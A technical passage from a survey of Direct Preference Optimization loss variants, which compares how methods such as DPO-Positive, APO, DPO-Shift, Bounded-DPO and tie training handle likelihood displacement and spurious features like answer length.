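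| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training worked best when the model's own answers were used for both the chosen and rejected sides, and the probability of the rejected answers also fell most slowly in that case. When the chosen answers came from outside the model, the smaller model did better with its own rejected answers, while the larger one did better with Qwen's. The refusal experiment is another reason to be cautious about using the model's own answers, because its harmful pairs came from the model being trained.

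*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied chosen answers from outside the student model at a larger scale, using Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each student first learned to imitate GPT-4o's verified solutions to programming problems, then trained with DPO on about 24,000 further problems. GPT-4o also supplied the chosen answers for DPO. The rejected answers came from either the student or a smaller model, and each failed at least one test.

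Rejected answers from smaller models gave better results in all 18 combinations the researchers tried. For the 14B student, replacing its own failures with those of a 3B model raised accuracy by 3.1 points on code and, in a separate experiment, by 1.9 points on mathematics. Smaller models also take less compute to run. *Olmo 3* had used a similar method, with rejected answers from a 0.6B model.

The benefit seems to come partly from how unlikely the rejected answers are under the reference model. For each problem, Cai and colleagues sampled eight failed solutions from the same small model and selected one by its likelihood, comparing only solutions of similar length that passed the same share of tests. The 14B student reached 63.1% accuracy when trained against unlikely failures from a 1.5B model, compared with 61.9% for likely ones.

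Squeezing seems to imply the opposite, since unlikely rejected answers should do the most damage. But squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favours, and these students had just learned to imitate correct solutions, so it may have strengthened those. If "6" had been the most likely token in the library example, pushing down "noon" would have made "6" even more likely. A student's own failures may also closely resemble the correct solution, which is the condition for likelihood displacement. These explanations are tentative, because the margins and log-probabilities that Cai and colleagues tracked during training did not predict which rejected answers would work best.

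They also tested how much of the benefit depends on the input. Replacing the rejected answers with gibberish of the same length did little more for the three larger students than continued fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. Using rejected answers from unrelated problems beat gibberish for every student, by up to 1.28 points. These mismatched answers still beat gibberish, by up to 0.73 points, when their code tokens were shuffled. Some of the improvement therefore came from discouraging features of the rejected code itself, whatever problem it was meant to solve, and a response-only reward could produce that part.

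## Which added terms control how far the rejected answer is pushed down?

Suppose policy A has log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected answer in the library pair, and policy B has −5 and −10. Both have a DPO loss of 0.474, although the chosen answer is less likely under B than it was before training. Almost any developer would choose A, and since 2024 researchers have proposed small changes to the loss that favour A. Some keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. Others weaken the push against the rejected answer or add more answers to the comparison.

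### Protecting the chosen answer

The simplest change adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues used it in 2024 in a method called Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The reference model gave the chosen library answer a log-probability of −20, so policy A gives it −18 and policy B gives it −25. If the answer has ten tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the total loss is 2.274 for A and 2.974 for B. Before training it was 2.693, so moving to B now increases the loss.

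The weight $\alpha$ on the likelihood term is hard to set. In the example from Cho and colleagues, one policy doubles the chosen answer's probability, while a second cuts it to a tenth and almost eliminates the rejected answer. The second policy has the lower DPO loss. Adding the likelihood term at $\alpha = 0.1$, without averaging over length, gives losses of 0.681 for the first policy and 0.469 for the second, so the second is still lower. At $\alpha = 1$ the losses are 0.882 and 3.366. The order changes at about $\alpha = 0.17$.

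Giving the likelihood term a large weight $\alpha$ turns training into supervised fine-tuning. DPO's push on the chosen answer, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, fades as $m$ grows and never exceeds 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The likelihood term pushes with a constant strength of $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 1$ it is at least ten times stronger. When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with this loss for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' probabilities moved towards 1 and the rejected ones' towards 0, far from the reference model. Averaging the likelihood term over length reduces its strength at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.005 for a 200-token answer, a tenth of DPO's push at the start of training.

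Developers still use this term. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains with the length-averaged version and reports better results than with plain DPO. *AIPO* (2024) adds it to another variant of DPO to steady the training. That variant had lowered the log-probabilities of both answers, yet the model's performance improved, so likelihood displacement is not always harmful.

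DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

Policy A incurs no penalty because its chosen answer has an implicit reward of +0.2, so its loss stays at 0.474. Policy B's chosen answer has an implicit reward of −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty of 0.5 cancels the whole margin, and the loss rises to 0.693, its value before training. The anchor in mDPO, the image method, uses the same implicit reward but adds its penalty as a separate term.

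Policy B can still offset the penalty by pushing the rejected answer down further. If the rejected answer's log-ratio falls from −10 to −15, the loss returns to 0.474 although the chosen answer has not recovered. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPO-Positive has the same basic flaw as DPO. In their small simulation it did behave like DPO, concentrating on the rejected answers and letting some unseen answers gain probability. In their run with the Qwen model, however, it raised the chosen answers' probabilities and stayed close to the reference model, so the penalty was enough in that run even though suppressing the rejected answers could in theory offset it.

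Both methods reuse log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so they add almost no computation. But neither limits how far training can push down the rejected answer's probability.

### Deciding which way each answer should move

An anchor on the chosen answer assumes that the chosen answer is worth protecting. It may not be. About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct, so making them more likely could make that model worse. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose two losses for the two situations:

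$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big)-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. It suits a dataset whose chosen answers are better than what the model writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and suits a model that is already better than its data. It lowers the chosen answer's probability on purpose, although the other methods treat such a fall as a fault. Both losses equal 0 before training. On APO-zero, policy A scores −0.124 and policy B −0.109, so A is slightly better. On APO-down, A scores −0.073 and B −0.245, so B is much better.

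APO-zero also limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected answer is pushed down. The rejected answer has its own sigmoid term, which starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below 0, so eliminating the answer lowers the loss by at most 0.5. The push on each answer is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r)\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)$, which is 0.25 at the start and 0.045 once the implicit reward reaches −3. The push therefore fades as the answer's own reward moves far from 0, whereas in DPO it fades when the margin is large. The drawback is that if training accidentally drives a chosen answer to −3, the push to bring it back is just as weak.

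On existing UltraFeedback pairs, APO-down did best, as expected. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and averaged the change in score over 18 checkpoints. APO-down improved the two scores by 0.64 and 3.52 points. DPO changed them by −0.74 and +2.85, and APO-zero by −1.99 and +1.26. The APO losses need no extra computation, but the developer has to judge beforehand whether the model or the data is better. This may also vary between pairs in the same dataset. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, as future work, scoring each pair with a reward model to choose its loss.

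### Scaling the rejected reward

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With $f = 0.5$, policy A has a scaled margin of $0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35$ and a loss of 0.533. Policy B has a scaled margin of $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$ and a loss of 0.693.

If both log-ratios fall by the same amount $c$, DPO's margin does not change, but the scaled margin shrinks by $\beta(1-f)c$, which raises the loss. This also explains why DPO-Positive gives policy B the same loss. When the chosen answer has dropped below its reference level, the expression inside DPO-Positive's sigmoid is $(1+\lambda)\hat r_w-\hat r_l$, which is $1+\lambda$ times DPO-Shift's expression with $f = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

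By the same arithmetic, if $f$ is above 1, the policy can reduce the loss without limit by making both answers less likely together. When Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

Their theory compares one training step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. To a first approximation, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by $(1-f)$ times a certain quantity more under DPO-Shift than under DPO. This quantity is positive when the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, the condition behind gradient entanglement, and it was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. Lowering $f$ protects the chosen answer more, but for 82% of the pairs it also slows the growth of the margin that DPO is meant to widen, which makes the ranking less reliable.

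Even a slight reduction has a large effect on the chosen answers. At $f = 0.95$, the losses of policies A and B barely differ, at 0.480 and 0.493. Yet after one pass over UltraFeedback with that setting, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen test answers, compared with 19.0 after DPO. A perplexity of 19 means that the model was as unsure of each token as if it had to pick among 19 equally likely ones.

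The evidence that this makes a better model is weak. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of $f$ on each of two models and scored them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates conversations. Only 10 of the 32 runs beat DPO. The best settings scored 6.74 for Llama 3 8B (DPO scored 6.51) and 7.04 for Qwen2 7B (DPO scored 6.88), but picking the highest of 16 scores produces some gain by luck alone. DPO-Shift did better when a judge model compared its answers directly with DPO's. But the judge also saw the dataset's reference answer and rated how close each response was to it, which favours a method designed to keep that kind of answer likely.

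### A floor under the rejected answer

However small $f$ is, an answer that keeps losing probability keeps lowering the loss. Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, removes that incentive. It replaces the policy's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's, $\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the two answers, the loss is

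$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log R_w-\log(\lambda R_l+1-\lambda)\big]\Big)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the rejected answer can add at most $\log 2$, or 0.693, to the bracket. Policy A's log-ratio of −3 already adds 0.645, and policy B's log-ratio of −10 adds only 0.048 more than that. A's loss is 0.570 and B's is 0.932, so B is much worse than no training.

If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen answer's probability can fall only so far, because $\log R_w$ must be at least $\log(\lambda R_l+1-\lambda)$, which is at least $\log(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen answer keeps at least half of its original probability. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

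The push also weakens early. Once the rejected answer has become 20 times less likely, Bounded-DPO pushes it down only about 5% as hard as it pushes the chosen answer up. A 20-fold reduction is plenty for a clumsy sentence, but a developer might want a dangerous answer to become much rarer. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9 lifts the cap from 0.693 to 2.3 and moves the loss closer to DPO.

Cho and colleagues compared the losses using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on IFEval, which measures instruction following, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

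| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO leads every column, but only by small margins. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the sampling error of a single score is close to two points, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. Their ablation is a little more reassuring, since Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ they tried.

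### Easing off once an answer is rare

Bounded-DPO measures how far an answer has fallen since training began. An answer that was improbable from the start gets the full push, and by Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing, those are the answers that do the damage. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, make the push depend on the answer's current probability instead:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w)-g\,\hat r(x,y_l)\Big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,[s-\tau]\big)$$

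In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the rejected answer's tokens, and $\tau = 0.1$. When $s$ is 0.15, the gate $g$ is 0.92, which is close to ordinary DPO. The gate falls to 0.50 when $s$ is 0.10 and to 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05, and it cannot go below 0.007. For a single pair at a single training step, this is DPO-Shift with $f$ set by the gate. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so it does not reward the policy for changing $g$.

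The gate also indirectly prolongs the strong upward push on the chosen answer. It shrinks the effective margin, so the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays high for longer than it would under DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues and recorded how the average log-probabilities changed. Cal-DPO, listed in the table, adds a term that moves the implicit rewards towards a fixed target.

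| Loss | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap between them | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | +7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | +8.5 | −1.4 |

DPO made unrelated answers even less likely than the rejected ones, while the model's single most likely outputs gained 5.9. Gate-DPO nearly stopped this, but it also left a smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers. Cal-DPO, which has no gate, did almost as well, so these figures support limiting the push in general more than they support using a gate to do it.

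A second version of the gate raises the same doubt. It sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005, which keeps $g$ at or above 0.44, so the gate can at most roughly halve the push. It still raised the chosen answers by 1.3. A run of DPO-Shift with a constant factor of 0.44 would show how much of the improvement comes from treating pairs differently.

With gating, the chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets that Mouiche and Bahi tested. Not every combination needed help, since the change for LLaMA-7B under plain DPO was −0.06 on one dataset and +1.13 on the other. It is less clear whether the models became better. Judge models preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52% and 69%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and Mouiche and Bahi leave standard benchmarks to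 future work. A result from Cai and colleagues' programming experiments may count against this approach. Their 14-billion-parameter student learned more from failures to which it assigned low probability, and those are the examples whose influence Gate-DPO reduces.

### A tie with every other answer

The limits described so far act on the rejected answer's reward. Proximalized Preference Optimization, in which Guo and colleagues restore DPO's missing regulariser, instead compares both answers with everything else the model could have written. It merges these other answers into a single item, the hyper response $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is one minus the sum of the labelled answers' probabilities, which training has already computed.

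The method then treats each labelled answer and the hyper response as tied. For a single pair, leaving out constants, the loss works out as

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)+\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\Big[T(\hat r_w-\hat r_{\mathcal{H}})+T(\hat r_l-\hat r_{\mathcal{H}})\Big], \qquad T(z) = \log\big(2+e^{z}+e^{-z}\big)$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The function $T$ is the loss on a comparison labelled each way equally often, and it is smallest when the two rewards are equal. The constant $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the labelled answers.

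For answers of ordinary length, the hyper response has nearly all the probability before and after training, so its implicit reward stays at about 0. The ties then pull each labelled answer's reward back towards 0 separately. At $\eta = 0.5$, the loss is 3.466 before training, 3.279 for policy A and 3.549 for policy B. The loss for this pair is lowest when the log-ratios are about +5.3 and −5.3, whereas plain DPO has no such optimum.

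The drawback of merging the other answers is that the loss determines their total probability but not how it is divided among them. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some of the probability that "No" and "Never" lost went to "Yes". Here, all the affirmative answers would be inside the hyper response, and one of them could still gain probability while the others lost it.

Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and compared each method's best result over a range of $\beta$. The new loss scored 29.0% on IFEval, compared with 19.2% for DPO, and 6.06 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.52. On ARC, a test of science questions, it scored slightly lower than DPO, at 61.3% compared with 61.8%. The new loss adds negligible computation. Sampling extra answers to estimate the regulariser would have taken far longer, since generating text is typically 10 to 100 times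 slower than training on it.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can learn a good deal from undesired answers if a strong enough regulariser limits changes to the rest of its behaviour. They labelled single answers from the Anthropic dialogues as desired or undesired and removed 99% of one group. With almost no undesired answers left, Pythia-6.9B won 48.9% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. With almost no desired answers left, it won 5.6% and repeated meaningless tokens. Strengthening the regulariser raised that to 57.2%, higher than the 53.4% the model reached on the full data.

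### Penalising an answer the model would give

The squeezing example suggested pushing down the model's own most likely mistake, but a dataset's rejected answer may be one the model would never have written. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a term to the loss that also penalises some of the model's own answers. These come from the reference model, which answers every prompt greedily before training, taking the most likely token at each step.

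The penalty comes from unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model forget particular data. The obvious way is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, but that push never stops and the model eventually collapses. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) takes the DPO loss instead and drops the chosen answer from it:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

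The loss cannot go below zero. The push against the answer is $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the answer's log-ratio. At $\beta = 0.1$, the push starts at 1 and drops to 0.54 at a log-ratio of −10 and 0.01 at −50. A larger $\beta$ makes the push fade much sooner. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses $\beta = 0.9$, which reduces the push to 0.13 at a log-ratio of −3. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the push stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

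A later version, SimNPO, drops the reference model too and averages the log-probability over the answer's length. Sun got the best results with this version. For the greedy answer $y_g$, the complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max(0,-r)\left[-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta_p}{|y_g|}\log\pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)-\gamma_p\right)\right]$$

with $r = \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The constants $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ shape the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty applies only while the policy finds the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one, and it grows with the size of that error. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −24, the factor in front of the bracket is 6.

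For both library policies, $r$ is 7, so the penalty does not apply and the loss stays at 0.474. The method does nothing about likelihood displacement once the pair is in the right order.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model and corrects for length, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 46.4% of comparisons with this method, up from 41.8% with DPO. Gemma 2 9B won 78.2%, up from 66.9%. The Llama model did worse with two other penalties. It won 43.9% with the original negative preference loss, and with a simpler penalty on each token's probability it won 41.4%, slightly less than with plain DPO. Sun ranked the settings by their scores on the same test, which inflates the final numbers. The method requires generating one answer for every prompt and computing a further log-probability during training.

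The gate compares the log-probabilities of whole answers, and a long answer almost always has a lower log-probability than a short one. The penalty may therefore stay on for pairs whose chosen answer is longer, even after the policy has learned them. The Llama model's average answer length did grow, from 1,909 to 2,057.

A greedy answer may also be good. If the reference model's greedy answer correctly gives the library's Friday closing time as 6 pm, the penalty pushes that answer down because the policy has misranked two others. Sun calls this an open question.

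### The two policies under each loss

The table lists the losses for the library pair at $\beta = 0.1$. The likelihood term and Gate-DPO use an assumed length of ten tokens per answer, and other settings are as above. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Before training | Policy A (+2, −3) | Policy B (−5, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 2.693 | 2.274 | 2.974 |
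| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.124 | −0.109 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.073 | −0.245 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.533 | 0.693 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Gate-DPO | 0.693 | 0.560 | 0.944 |
| Proximalized Preference Optimization | 3.466 | 3.279 | 3.549 |
| DPO + greedy-answer penalty | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Most of these losses distinguish between the two policies, and several are higher for policy B than for an untrained model. As a group, they largely fix likelihood displacement. APO-zero is weaker than its description suggests, because its loss is still lower for policy B than for an untrained model. The drop in the rejected answer's likelihood reduces the loss by more than the drop in the chosen answer's likelihood increases it.

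But all ten losses depend only on how probable the answers are, so they still omit the annotator's reason for the preference. None compares the pair under two different inputs, so none rules out a reward that depends only on the response. Gate-DPO comes closest to treating rejected answers individually, but its gate would protect an implausible lie and an awkwardly worded truth equally if they were equally improbable.

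### Pairs that differ only in the mistake

Information about the mistake can come from the pair itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues let the model being trained write the rejected answer, then had GPT-4 Turbo revise it, changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen answer, so the error was almost the only difference the loss could act on. For the library question, "It closes at 8 pm" would become "It closes at 6 pm".

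They made 32,000 of these contrastive revisions and compared them with three other datasets built on the same prompts. The first used existing UltraFeedback pairs, in which both answers come from other models. In the second, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. The table shows the tokens the two answers share, as a percentage of all distinct tokens in either, and the average change on the earlier version of MixEval-Hard.

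| Pairs | Shared tokens | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing UltraFeedback answers | 18% | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Model's own answers, judged | 39% | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Contrastive revisions | 43% | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answers as chosen | 24% | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote or revised every chosen answer in the last two rows, but only the revisions improved the model. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers raised the score slightly, by 0.49, so the harm came from contrasting those answers with rejected ones that differed in many irrelevant ways, not from the answers themselves.

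Revisions bring the two answers close together, and Razin and colleagues found the worst likelihood displacement in that case. That may be why training on revisions needed an anchor. DPO on the revised pairs lowered the score on this version of the test and raised it by 2.77 on the later version. APO-zero raised it by 2.93 on this version and by 4.39 on the later one.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues emphasise a 7.65-point gain, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but that comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected using the test itself. They also recommend APO-zero for training on the model's own judged answers, where it had the best single checkpoint but a lower average than APO-down.

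Each revised pair requires a stronger model to do the editing, and that model sometimes changes more than the mistake. In one example, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants, and the model miscounts the Parisian ones as two. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number to three but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The loss rewards both changes. Even a perfect revision identifies only which words were wrong, so changing "8" to "6" does not show the model that the notice is what makes 8 wrong.

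## Can the reason for a preference be put into the training signal?

The chosen library answer, "It closes at 6 pm on Friday", is more accurate than the rejected one, "It closes at 8 pm", but it is also longer. If the chosen answers in a dataset are usually more accurate and longer, accuracy and length each predict the label, and the model can't determine from the label alone which was the reason for the preference.

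### One label, two reasons

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study this problem in a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Core features, such as accuracy, determine how good an answer is. Spurious features, such as length, only tend to accompany good answers in the training data. With one feature of each kind, the policy is

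$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta_c\,\phi_c(x,y)+\theta_s\,\phi_s(x,y)\big)$$

Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen answer's value of a feature minus the rejected answer's, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the change in a weight since training began. The margin is then

$$m = \beta\big(\tilde\theta_c\,\Delta\phi_c+\tilde\theta_s\,\Delta\phi_s\big)$$

so DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between answers. Suppose every chosen answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than its rejected partner. The table compares three policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

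| Policy | $\tilde\theta_c$ (accuracy) | $\tilde\theta_s$ (length) | Loss on the training pairs | Margin when the accurate answer is one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on accuracy | 5 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| Relies on length | 0 | 5 | 0.474 | −0.5 |
| Relies on both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.474 | 0 |

All three policies have the same loss. Each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so DPO arrives at the third policy, which has no learned preference when the accurate answer is the shorter one.

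### When length gets a weight of its own

In real data, accuracy and length don't always go together. For small margins, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{m}{4}$. Substituting this into the gradient and setting its average to zero gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$ and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. From this, Moya and colleagues derive two sources of spurious weight. Chosen answers may be longer on average, or differences in length may be correlated with differences in accuracy. If either holds, they prove, DPO will "generically" give length some weight, even with unlimited data.

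The word "generically" excludes an important case. Suppose annotators choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time and ignore length, but the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 75% of pairs. If each difference is $+1$ or $-1$, the averages are $\mu = (0.6, 0.3)$ and the correlation entry of $\Sigma$ is 0.5. Both of the theorem's conditions hold, yet the two sources cancel exactly and the solution is $\tilde\theta_c = 1.2/\beta$ and $\tilde\theta_s = 0$. If the model can measure accuracy perfectly and the labels depend on nothing else, it will learn to disregard length given enough data.

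Length keeps a weight when it helps predict the label even after accounting for accuracy. Annotators may like long answers, or they may notice some quality that often comes with length but that the model can't measure. Suppose the chosen answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs and, independently, longer in 70%. The exact DPO solution then has $\beta\tilde\theta_c = \log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and $\beta\tilde\theta_s = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. A wrong answer that is two units longer than the right one scores 0.31 higher.

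Adding more pairs from the same source makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise but doesn't reduce the true value. Moya and colleagues therefore split the error after deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift term, which remains if length stops predicting quality.

### Training on ties

Their remedy keeps the DPO loss unchanged and adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, here length. A coin toss decides which answer counts as chosen, so the average loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of 0, as it is for two pairs with opposite labels. Because the answers differ only in length, training can bring the margin to 0 only by reducing the weight on length.

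If the data in the last example contain equal numbers of ordinary pairs and ties, with length differences of one unit in both, the scaled weight on length falls from 0.85 to 0.32. The weight on accuracy barely changes, from 1.39 to 1.34, so the right answer now beats the wrong one that is two units longer. Ties reduce the weight on length more when their length differences are larger. For small margins, Moya and colleagues prove that if the variance of these differences is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, an equal mixture cuts the spurious weight to at most a sixth of its value without ties.

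The experiment used a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while fields such as building age, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
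|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The model became much more robust and did no worse on familiar data. It is puzzling that it did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. If ties had only reduced the model's reliance on the spurious fields, it should still have done worse with the correlation reversed. Either the training overcorrected and the model came to count those fields against a hotel, or the test pairs with no correlation are harder for some other reason.

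Ties are hard to find in real data. If a developer suspects that length or formatting is the spurious feature, they can create a tie by rewriting an answer to change that feature while preserving the content. If the spurious feature is unknown, Moya and colleagues suggest building ties across prompts. For example, two answers taken from unrelated prompts are about equally useless as replies to the library question. These ties would also penalise a reward that depends only on the response, because it would still score the more polished answer higher.

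A reader of *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better* (2026), a post that introduces the method, described a deeper limit. Developers usually can't observe true quality and have only judgements of it, some careful and some hasty. Training on answers that tie under careful judgement can teach a model not to exploit hasty judgement, but it can't correct mistakes that careful judges also make, as conceded in the reply to the comment.

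### Which ties are worth using?

Ties cost computation, and many of them have little effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the average gradient on a tie with spurious difference $d$ and margin $m$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

A tie changes nothing if the policy already scores both answers equally, because the gradient is zero. To find the useful ties, the method first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how much each candidate tie would reduce the spurious part of the model's margins. A rule that takes less computation keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction and needs no gradients. Under a simplifying assumption about how the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which is 0.12 at a margin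 of 0.5 and 1.52 at a margin of 2.

They tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reversing the spurious correlation after training. In a version of the hotel task, the model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time after training with the 500 ties that had the largest margins, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the safe answers in training usually contained more emojis. It chose correctly 68.4% of the time with the largest-margin ties and 59.3% with random ties. The rule that takes less compute did about as well as the full estimate on the hotel task and better on the safety task.

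In this version of the hotel task, quality also includes a random component that the profiles don't reveal. The spurious fields are correlated with overall quality, so they can carry information about that hidden component, which makes them useful to DPO here.

In both tasks, the researchers knew the spurious feature and could change it without affecting quality. On natural data, a rewrite might accidentally make an answer worse, and the policy may then correctly give that pair a large margin. Selecting by margin would pick that pair, and its random label would train the model to disregard a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties to future work.

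### Adding a written explanation to the loss

A tie can rule out one reason for a preference, but it doesn't state the right one. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a rationale to every preference pair. They factor the joint probability of the preference and its rationale $z$ by the chain rule:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l,\, z \mid x) = p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; p(z \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

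DPO already models the first factor. For the second, the policy receives the prompt, both answers and the verdict, and learns to produce the explanation. The loss for rationale-enriched DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\big]$$

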